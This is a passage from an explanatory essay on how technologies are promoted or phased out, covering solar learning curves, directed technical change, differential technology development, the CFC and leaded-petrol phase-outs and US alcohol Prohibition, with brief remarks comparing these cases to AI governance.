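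The result depends heavily on the learning rate. VDMA's *ITRPV 17 Edition* (2026), a technology roadmap from the German engineering association, gives 26% for 1976 to 2025, and Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7%. At 26%, a tenfold fall needs only 7.6 doublings, which take 24 years at the slower growth rate and 13 at the faster one.

### What happened to the price of solar panels

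Solar panels cost $115 per watt in 1975 and $0.26 in 2022, in 2021 dollars, according to Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023). Its yearly figures can be used to check the formula.

| Period | Yearly growth in cumulative capacity | Yearly fall in price | Learning rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 39% | 10% | 21% |
| 1990–2000 | 18% | 6% | 23% |
| 2000–2010 | 43% | 9% | 17% |
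| 2010–2022 | 31% | 16% | 36% |

From 1980, the price took 29 years to fall tenfold, while capacity grew by an average of 32% a year. With a learning rate of 20%, the formula predicts 26 years. From 2000, the same fall took 17 years, against a prediction of 21. A single learning rate therefore fits half a century well, but the formula is much less reliable over a few years. Between 2004 and 2007 the price rose by 11% although capacity nearly tripled, because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon. It then fell by 77% in four years as new factories opened.

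Some of the 36% in the last row may come from the data. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) explains that the series joins three sources and uses European market prices from 2010 on. The series also tracks prices, which include profits or losses, while Wright's formula is about costs.

Governments did much to set the pace. In the 1970s the US government bought solar panels in batches, with stricter specifications each time, but the Reagan administration then made deep cuts to spending on solar energy. By the 1990s growth had slowed to 18% a year, and the price fell more slowly than in any other period in the table. Japan began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany passed a law that made grid operators buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for their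 power. Fraunhofer ISE says in a presentation that the business models this policy made possible triggered solar's success. Chinese companies built factories to supply European demand, and China introduced its own fixed price in 2011.

It is hard to tell how much subsidies lowered the price of solar panels, because people also buy more panels when the price falls, and panel makers borrowed methods from the electronics industry that would have improved anyway. The slow 1990s are some evidence that volume mattered, since electronics advanced quickly in that decade but panel prices didn't fall any faster.

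If volume did drive the price, faster growth in the 1990s would have lowered it sooner. If solar capacity had grown as fast in that decade as it did in the 2000s, it would have reached its 2010 level by about 2005. The extra panels would have cost little by the energy industry's standards, because doubling a tiny industry takes very few panels. Multiplying each year's new capacity by that year's price gives about $9 billion for all the panels installed worldwide from 1975 to 2000, which is what companies invested in fossil-fuel supply every three or four days in 2025.

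Jäger-Waldau puts the world's solar capacity at the end of 2025 at 2,953 gigawatts, 697 of them added that year, and reports forecasts for 2026 that range from a shrinking market to about 750 gigawatts of additions. If additions stayed near 700 gigawatts a year, capacity would take more than four years to double again.

Solar panel prices have also stopped falling for now. Panels cost about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, after two years in which too many factories had driven prices down, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). Prices rose sharply over the following weeks as sellers adjusted to more expensive cells and to China's removal of a tax rebate on exports, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026). By 17 November 2026 the Chinese export price was $0.106 per watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module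 export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026).

Panels are only part of the cost of solar power. IRENA found that the average cost of electricity from solar farms did not change between 2024 and 2025, because more expensive financing and slightly lower output per panel cancelled out the savings on equipment.

### Directed technical change: where researchers choose to work

The learning curve describes improvement as a by-product of production. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, instead studied what researchers choose to improve. In their model, a clean sector and a dirty sector supply the inputs for everything the economy consumes. Each researcher picks a sector, and a success improves one of that sector's machines. Each success builds on earlier ones, so research in the more advanced sector yields more.

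Researchers go where they expect the most profit, which depends on four ratios between the clean and the dirty sector:

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (chance of success) × (price)^(1/(1−α)) × (workforce) × (productivity)

The exponent contains α, the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one third. The price term favours the backward sector, because its product is scarcer and sells for more. The workforce term favours the larger sector, where an inventor can sell more machines, and the productivity term favours the more advanced one.

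Whether researchers work on the clean or the dirty input depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two. With an elasticity of 3, for example, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input raises the relative use of the clean one by about 3%. When the elasticity is above 1, the larger and more advanced sector attracts the researchers. Fossil fuels start ahead, so without policy all the researchers work on them, the gap widens, and dirty production grows until the environment collapses.

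A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. While it lasts, clean machines improve and dirty ones do not. Once the clean machines are slightly better, profit alone is enough to keep researchers working on them, and the government can withdraw the subsidy.

A temporary subsidy can still last decades. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a sector improves by about 2% a year when all the researchers work on it. If dirty machines start out twice as productive, clean ones need about 35 years to catch up. Each year of delay puts the dirty sector another 2% ahead, which adds roughly another year of subsidy. With an elasticity of substitution of 10 and a very low discount rate, they calculate that a ten-year delay does as much damage as permanently cutting consumption by 8.5%.

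The optimistic result holds only for strong substitutes, with an elasticity of at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third. The environment must also be in good enough condition to survive the transition. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary subsidy still moves researchers to clean technology, but that technology makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy keeps buying more of the dirty input too. Preventing disaster then takes permanent regulation. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, like cars and roads, and in the model only stopping economic growth prevents disaster.

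Even among strong substitutes, replacement times vary widely. With an elasticity of substitution of 10, clean inputs make up 90% of production after 30 years of the best policy. With an elasticity of 3, reaching that share takes more than a century, even if all researchers switch to clean technology at once. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the true elasticity. They chose these two values to show how much it affects the timing.

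Their best policy combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with the research subsidy, which changes what researchers work on. In one of their cases, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start.

Solar power fits the model fairly well, with two reservations. First, the German law paid for electricity, not research, and the model leaves out learning from production, which was one of the main ways panels got cheaper. Second, solar electricity is a close substitute for coal power only if it can be stored for use at night. Batteries have made this much easier. By Jäger-Waldau's figures, moving 30% of a solar farm's daily output to the hours when people need it adds roughly $20 per megawatt-hour. Aviation fuel and cement have no substitute as close, so a few decades of support for clean research may not be enough there.

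For technologies other than energy, the first question is how closely a safer version can match what the original does. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs without changing what a refrigerator does, but people still dispute whether narrow AI tools could replace general systems in the same way.

### Differential technology development

Governments can also reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development and applied it to advanced AI. Sandberg defines the principle as "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This means delaying technologies that raise a risk and speeding up those that lower it.

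Bostrom cares about the order in which technologies arrive because bans may only postpone them. He conjectured that unless research stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible. If so, a government can't prevent a dangerous technology from arriving, but it may be able to choose what arrives first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination, which inventors could in principle have developed before ships began to cross the oceans. Had they done so, Europeans would not have brought such deadly epidemics to the Americas.

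An example of delay is the secrecy that the US government imposed on a method of enriching uranium with lasers. It then matters which technologies to hurry, and Sandberg distinguishes three types:

- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. From the 1960s the United States fitted its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevent anyone from using them without a code.
- A defensive technology protects people and leaves the risky one as it is. Cryptographers are designing encryption that quantum computers cannot break, before anyone has a quantum computer able to break today's.
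- A substitute technology takes the risky one's place, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it takes fewer people. If twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, all of them must refrain, whereas a vaccine needs only one of twenty possible funders to pay for it. New funding also meets less resistance than a ban. However, he concedes that the approach fails where the two sides are competing for the same resources.

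*Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink with Sandberg and others, argues that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread. Solar power is evidence for this, because it became cheap while fossil fuels were supplying most of the world's energy. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), changes the name but keeps the argument, and also proposes the approach for synthetic biology and AI.

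The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces scatter radar waves. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. If censors whose job was to spot military secrets failed to see the work's military use, a research funder will make mistakes too.

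Sandberg accepts that prediction often fails, but he thinks some cases are easy. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and make other inventions possible.

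Sandberg considers the principle very clear in the case of AI, since powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it came before any method of making it safe. But the principle is hard to apply, because safety research is difficult to tell apart from research that makes AI more powerful. Researchers developed the technique of training AI on human feedback partly to make systems do what people want, and it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell to hundreds of millions of people. Sandberg also mentions an argument for hurrying AI itself, because a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. So people who agree on the principle can still disagree about whether to delay AI or speed it up.

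## Phase-out: how CFCs and leaded petrol were withdrawn

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped develop both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). At General Motors in 1921, he found that adding a lead compound to petrol stops engines from knocking. In 1928, he and his colleagues chose CFCs as a refrigerant that would not burn or poison anyone. CFCs made kitchens safer, because refrigerators had used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks killed people. Both products later did great harm worldwide, and both have now almost disappeared. Countries phased out CFCs under a single treaty but withdrew leaded petrol one by one.

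### CFCs: from theory to treaty in thirteen years

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, which do not break down in the lower atmosphere, drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland made this prediction, nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

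Manufacturers removed CFCs from spray cans first. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to propane, butane or a hand pump, often for less money. Many shoppers had already stopped buying CFC sprays when the US government banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. World production fell for several years, but the use of CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and circuit-board cleaning kept growing, and by 1987 the world was making more CFCs than in 1974.

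The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It also looked for replacements, found that the promising ones would cost several times as much, and dropped most of the work around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely.

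In May 1985 three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs and said that it could have replacements ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They did not yet know what had caused the hole. Two weeks later, scientists announced that their research flights had linked it to chlorine.

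DuPont resisted a complete phase-out for six more months. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, opened in late 1990.

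### Was it easy because substitutes existed?

Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were already available, but the main substitute for refrigerators and cars did not go on sale until three years after governments had signed the treaty and sixteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Chemists knew of the compound, but somebody still had to test its toxicity, work out how to make it in bulk and find a new lubricant, since it would not mix with the oil in existing compressors. Companies had little reason to pay for this work while the cheaper CFCs remained legal. This weakens a common objection to using CFCs as a precedent, that the phase-out was easy because substitutes existed.

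Limits also led users to look for alternatives they had ignored. Four months after the signing, AT&T and a small chemical company, Petroferm, presented a solvent made from citrus peel that could replace CFC-113 for cleaning circuit boards. The Canadian telephone maker Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to stop using CFC solvents and saved about $4 million on chemicals and waste disposal.

The sceptics are right, however, that the prospect of substitutes decided how strict the limits on CFCs became. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve CFC use, and European countries could get most of the way there by giving up spray cans. In 1990, once producers had said they could replace the rest, governments agreed to end CFC use entirely. The limits also brought the substitutes to market. If DuPont's chemists had found no substitutes in the 1970s, the 1987 treaty might have looked much the same,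 but it is hard to believe that the 1990 agreement would have.

The CFC industry was also unusually easy to deal with. Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the chemicals brought in only about 2% of DuPont's sales. The replacements sold for more, and few companies had the expertise to make them, so a ban that applied to every producer could even raise DuPont's profits. Frontier AI is also made by only a few companies, but it is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

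The United States also had an unusual incentive. Government economists estimated in the late 1980s that the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country joined, they estimated, cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion. The economist Scott Barrett, who has emphasized these figures, points out that in most international problems a country that acts alone loses more than it gains.

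### How the Montreal Protocol works

The Protocol limits what each country produces and what it consumes, and it defines consumption so that governments can calculate it without inspecting any users:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The limits apply to the total for a group of chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6. A country could therefore cut whichever uses were cheapest to give up. Owners could keep their old refrigerators, which have continued to leak CFCs.

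The first limits were modest, and later meetings tightened them quickly.

| Meeting | CFC limit for richer countries | CFC limit for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |

The speed was possible because the treaty has separate rules for adding a chemical and for tightening the limits on one it already covers. A new chemical needs an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A tighter limit needs only an "adjustment", which binds every member automatically some months later. Members try to agree by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries can adopt the adjustment. No single group can block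 it the way a minority blocked wording on fossil fuels at the climate talks in Antalya. The Protocol also requires members to review the limits against new scientific assessments at least every four years, so a meeting was already scheduled whenever a bad finding came out.

The deadlines exempted essential uses, meaning those that were necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that had no acceptable alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to push the drug into the lungs, and a few countries kept making them well after 2010. The phase-out still hurt some patients. When the United States withdrew CFC inhalers for the common drug albuterol at the end of 2008, patients lost the cheap generic versions, and the average that insured patients paid per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25.

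Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. They got the later deadlines in the table and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Fund is still the most contested part of the bargain. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that governments provided a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Only $360 million of that is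 new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier contributions.

From 1990, members of the Protocol could not import CFCs from non-members. They were later banned from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs from them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers among the members. Barrett considers this the cleverest part of the design, since staying out meant losing more trade with every country that joined. The effect of this threat is hard to separate from that of the Fund, because most poorer countries joined after both existed. Every country in the world has now ratified the Protocol.

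### The state of the ozone layer

The world was making more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Members have since phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. These chemicals last for decades in the air, so the ozone layer has responded slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

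The last full UN assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a web page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year reveals little about recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather over Antarctica. The 2025 hole was small and closed early. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold. NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century. A scientist it quotes estimated that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had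 held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Steinbrecht (2026), reviewing the 2025 data, also describes a slow decline in these chemicals since about 2000 that has had little effect on the swings from year to year.

### Secret production in China and a legal gap

By 2010 every country reported producing almost no CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make plastic foam. The remaining emissions, from old foam and equipment, should then have kept falling. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed that CFC-11 emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. The most likely explanation was that someone had started making CFC-11 again.

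A team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol compared readings taken at stations in South Korea and Japan when the wind blew from different directions. In 2019 it traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency had already approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 of the 21 companies it contacted admitted to using CFC-11. They used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, with more than half of the drop in eastern China.

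The case shows that large-scale cheating on the Protocol can be detected, though detection took about six years and depended on scientists who were not looking for violations. The cheating was small compared with past production, equal to a few per cent of what the world made each year in the 1980s. Scientists never located the source of about half of the increase in emissions, because most of the world has no monitoring station close enough. A secret AI training run would leave no trace in the air, although it would need large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

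Detection may be getting harder. In September 2026, WMO warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, the members of the Protocol discussed new stations in regions that have few, but failed to agree on how to run them. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant, also do not match the emissions that countries report. The members asked for more research and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

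The Protocol's exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, may do more damage than the cheating did. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of the material escapes, according to a study in *Nature Communications* described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Negotiators had expected feedstock use to shrink and only about 0.5% to escape. At current rates this would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date differs from the assessment's 2040 for most of the world, probably because the two measure different things, so the seven-year delay is the more useful figure.

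The HFCs that replaced CFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but many of them trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs as well, with cuts of 80% or more by 2047 for most countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all members have met their first targets. If countries carry it out in full, the amendment should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The agreement came 26 years after the first HFC-134a plants, but it was relatively easy to reach because the limits, the Fund and the trade rules already existed and needed only a new list of chemicals.

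### Leaded petrol in the United States, 1973–1996

Lead was a known poison when Midgley put it into petrol, but American sales resumed after a brief suspension in 1925. The phase-out began almost half a century later, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which American car makers planned to fit from the 1975 model year to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made larger filling stations offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. As new cars with converters replaced older ones, demand shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol.

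The EPA also limited the lead in petrol on health grounds, with rules issued in 1973 that the lead industry fought in court and lost by a single vote. The limits on the average lead content then tightened in steps:

- 0.5 grams per gallon averaged over all petrol, leaded and unleaded, by 1980
- 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol from late 1982
- 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol from July 1985
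- 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol from January 1986

In 1990 Congress banned lead in fuel for road vehicles, starting in 1996. The ban changed little when it took effect, since leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of sales in 1995.

Refineries did have a substitute for lead. They could raise the octane of petrol, its resistance to knocking, by processing it further, but the equipment cost much more per gallon for a small old refinery than for a large modern one. A uniform limit would have forced both to make the same cut. From late 1982 the EPA instead let refineries trade. A refinery that stayed below the limit in a given quarter earned credits, in grams of lead:

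credits = (limit − lead actually used per gallon) × gallons of leaded petrol

Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. A modern refinery that makes 100 million gallons with 0.8 grams in each earns 30 million credits, one for each gram under its limit. An old refinery that makes 50 million gallons with 1.7 grams in each is 30 million grams over its limit and can buy those credits. Together they use 165 million grams in 150 million gallons, an average of 1.1 grams per gallon, which meets the limit. The modern refinery makes most of the cuts because it can do so more cheaply.

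In 1985 the EPA added banking, which let refineries save credits for later. A refinery that made 10 million gallons with 0.2 grams of lead per gallon in late 1985, when the limit was 0.5, could bank 3 million grams. In 1986, when the limit had dropped to 0.1, it could use them to make 7.5 million gallons at 0.5 grams while it waited for new equipment. Banking moved some lead from 1985 into later years without increasing the total. The credits expired at the end of 1987.

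Over half of refineries traded lead credits in 1985, far more than in earlier American experiments with pollution credits. The EPA estimated that banking saved about $250 million a year, roughly 20% of what the same reductions would have cost without it. The agency had designed the scheme itself, so its estimate is not independent, but later research supports the mechanism behind it. The economists Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that trading made low-cost refineries more likely, relative to high-cost ones, to install lead-replacing equipment, as a well-functioning market should. The scheme also needed policing, because some companies claimed credits they had not earned. Government auditors complained in 1986 that the EPA was slow to check the reports.

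The EPA's analysis of the 0.1-gram limit found that the benefits would far exceed the costs. The limit would cost refineries about $600 million in 1986, less than a cent for each gallon of petrol sold in the country. Drivers would save about $900 million on maintenance in the same year, because lead corrodes exhausts and fouls spark plugs. The limit would therefore pay for itself even without counting the benefits to children's health. The Reagan administration had taken office intending to relax the lead rules, but it ended up tightening them.

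Cutting lead from petrol quickly lowered blood lead levels in the United States. Between the late 1970s and 1988–1991, the average level in children aged one to five fell by about three-quarters, from 15 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder in the same years, so petrol does not explain the whole drop. But in a national survey that ran from 1976 to 1980, blood lead fell by more than a third, closely following the month-by-month decline in the lead that refineries used, while lead from solder and old paint did not follow that timetable.

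### The last country, 2021

Other countries phased out leaded petrol at very different speeds. Japan had almost eliminated it by the early 1980s, while the European Union and China ended most sales around 2000. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme started a campaign to end the use of leaded petrol worldwide, 117 countries still used it. Many of them imported their fuel or had a single state refinery, so the decision was often up to a few officials.

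Innospec, the last major producer of the lead additive for petrol, pleaded guilty in 2010 in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. In Iraq, the company had also paid to ensure that a competing additive failed its test. Unlike DuPont, Innospec had no profitable replacement for the product it was losing.

Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, a hundred years after Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead additive reduces engine knock. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.4 trillion a year. Those figures are extrapolated from a few well-studied countries to the whole world, so they show only the rough scale of the benefit. Small piston-engined aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel because manufacturers and regulators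 have been slow to approve a replacement that works in every engine.

### How announced phase-outs go wrong

People can use the time before a deadline to adapt or to find ways around it. Most worryingly, a promise to restrict fossil fuels later can cause companies to extract them faster now, an effect the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox in 2008.

Suppose a mine owner can sell a tonne of coal today for a profit of $40, or leave it in the ground and sell it in ten years for a profit of $60. At 4% interest, $60 in ten years is worth 60 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about $40.50, today, so the owner does slightly better by waiting. Then the government announces a tax of $30 a tonne that will begin in ten years. If the owner has to bear the tax, the later sale is worth only about $20 today, and the owner does better by selling now. When many owners do the same, the price of coal falls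 and people burn more of it before the tax begins. A tax that starts at once and does not rise too steeply avoids this problem.

The evidence suggests that the prospect of limits does raise emissions before they take effect, but only slightly. In 2010 a climate bill that would have limited American emissions from 2013 collapsed in the Senate. Derek Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, found that coal futures rose on the news, suggesting that the expected limits had been holding prices down. He calculated that the prospect of the bill had already added more than 12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of what the United States emitted in a year. Another team studied the American limits on sulphur dioxide, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell in between, as Sinn's theory predicts, but power stations did not burn more of the high-sulphur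 coal. Long contracts and the limits of existing mines and boilers probably leave less room to burn coal early than the theory assumes.

AI companies may have more room to act before a ban takes effect. A rule that banned training runs above a certain size from a certain date would give them a reason to finish their largest runs before then. They could keep using those models for as long as the rule allowed, whereas coal can be burned only once.

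Smuggling follows when a product is scarce in one country and legal in another. When production of CFC-12 for the US market ended in 1996, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on it. A steep federal tax had already raised its price, while Russia and several poorer countries could still make it cheaply. Smugglers brought in an estimated 10,000 tonnes or more a year in the mid-1990s, often labelled as recycled gas, and customs officers in Miami ranked it second only to drugs among smuggled goods by value. The later deadlines that had persuaded poorer countries to join also kept the smugglers supplied. The trade in banned refrigerants continues elsewhere. African campaigners complained of illegal and mislabelled gas at the 2026 meeting, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, though they gave no quantities. The members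 again put off a decision on new measures against it.

The phase-out of methyl bromide involved both stockpiling and postponed deadlines. Farmers inject this ozone-destroying gas into the soil to kill pests, mainly before planting strawberries and tomatoes. American law originally required production to end in 2001, but in 1998 Congress moved the date to 2005 to match the Protocol's deadline for richer countries. In 2005, the United States still had exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The test for these exemptions was looser than the one for inhalers, because a farmer needed only to show that losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption" and that no feasible alternative existed. Meanwhile, American companies held about 13,000 tonnes from before the deadline, roughly half the amount used in 1991, and the government was still approving new production.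 Californian strawberry growers used their last exempted methyl bromide in 2016, fifteen years after the original deadline.

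## Prohibition and moratorium: when stopping works

Smuggling caused some trouble for the CFC phase-out but did not stop it. It did far more damage to the American ban on alcohol, the best-known prohibition in history, which lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. Several other bans have largely held, including those on cloning babies, lasers that blind soldiers and biological weapons. The alcohol ban's failure therefore needs a more specific explanation than the common claim that prohibition fails.

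### Alcohol in the United States, 1920–1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbade anyone to make, sell, transport, import or export "intoxicating" drinks. Only after the states had ratified it did Congress define the word, in the Volstead Act, setting the limit at half of one per cent alcohol. This ruled out beer and wine as well as spirits. Brewers had expected ordinary beer to stay legal, and many voters had wanted to close the saloons without giving up their own drinks. People could still drink at home with family and guests, doctors could prescribe liquor, and churches could use wine. Grape growers could also legally sell concentrate, which customers turned into wine themselves.

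Prohibition closed most of the legal alcohol industry in the United States. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) reports that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. The number of wineries fell from 318 to 27, and the number of legal retailers fell by nine-tenths.

Drinking fell much less, though nobody knows exactly how much, because illegal sales weren't recorded. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They concluded that it dropped at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed within several years to 60–70%. The economist Clark Warburton had earlier estimated that Americans bought about 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, a figure the Cato Institute cites in arguing that the ban failed. Indirect estimates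 like these can mislead, since badly made liquor kills more people per bottle and the police may arrest more drunks in one year than another even if drinking hasn't changed.

Some of the fall also had other causes. Dills (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, across states and years. National prohibition reduced them by about 10–20%, while the earlier state bans had hardly any effect. Cirrhosis deaths mostly reflect heavy drinking, and by Blocker's account those who wanted liquor badly enough could still find it.

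Blocker nevertheless thinks the ban partly worked. Just after repeal, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person of drinking age, less than half the 2.6 gallons they drank before the ban. That comparison overstates the ban's effect, because 2.6 gallons was the highest level since the Civil War and few people had money for drink in the Depression. Blocker's better evidence is that consumption was still only about 2 gallons in the prosperous 1950s and did not pass its pre-ban peak until the early 1970s. Miron and Zwiebel, by contrast, estimate that it returned to roughly its pre-ban level within about a decade of repeal. Either way, the ban seems to have reduced drinking, but by less as the illegal market grew.

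That market favoured the strongest drinks. Beer consumption collapsed while spirits consumption recovered, probably because a truckload of whisky holds around ten times as much alcohol as a truckload of beer. Gangs already existed, but smuggling and bootlegging made them rich, and drink cases overloaded the courts. Some of the liquor was poisonous. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) compares death rates in cities that became legally "wet" again at different times after 1933. It finds that repeal was associated with an 11.6% fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes accidental poisoning.

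The way Prohibition was set up made enforcement weak. The amendment gave the federal government and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it. The Anti-Saloon League, the main group behind the ban, expected state police and courts to do most of the enforcement, so it did not press Congress for a large federal force. States that disliked the ban could make little effort to enforce it, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923.

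Even so, in 1928 voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported the ban, over a candidate who openly opposed it. Blocker argues that the Depression changed their minds, since legal alcohol promised jobs and tax revenue. Federal revenue from spirits had fallen from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. Specially elected state conventions ratified the Twenty-First Amendment on 5 December 1933. It is the only amendment that repeals another, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Amendments & Statutes*.

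Blocker's account better explains when Prohibition was repealed than why it was weak. Millions of people wanted alcohol, anyone could make it in a kitchen or a barn, and 48 states shared responsibility for enforcement. A milder law that allowed beer might have lasted longer, as Blocker concedes, because fewer people would have resisted it.

### Cloning babies

Governments banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby as a genetic copy of another person, before anyone could do it. In February 1997 news broke that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and many governments promptly banned the same thing in humans or announced that they already had. Others thought the bans were futile. The American physicist Richard Seed said that if he did not clone a human someone else would, and in February 2001 a Wired cover story predicted a human clone within twelve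 months. Dave Karpf, who studies the history of such predictions, points out that none of this happened.

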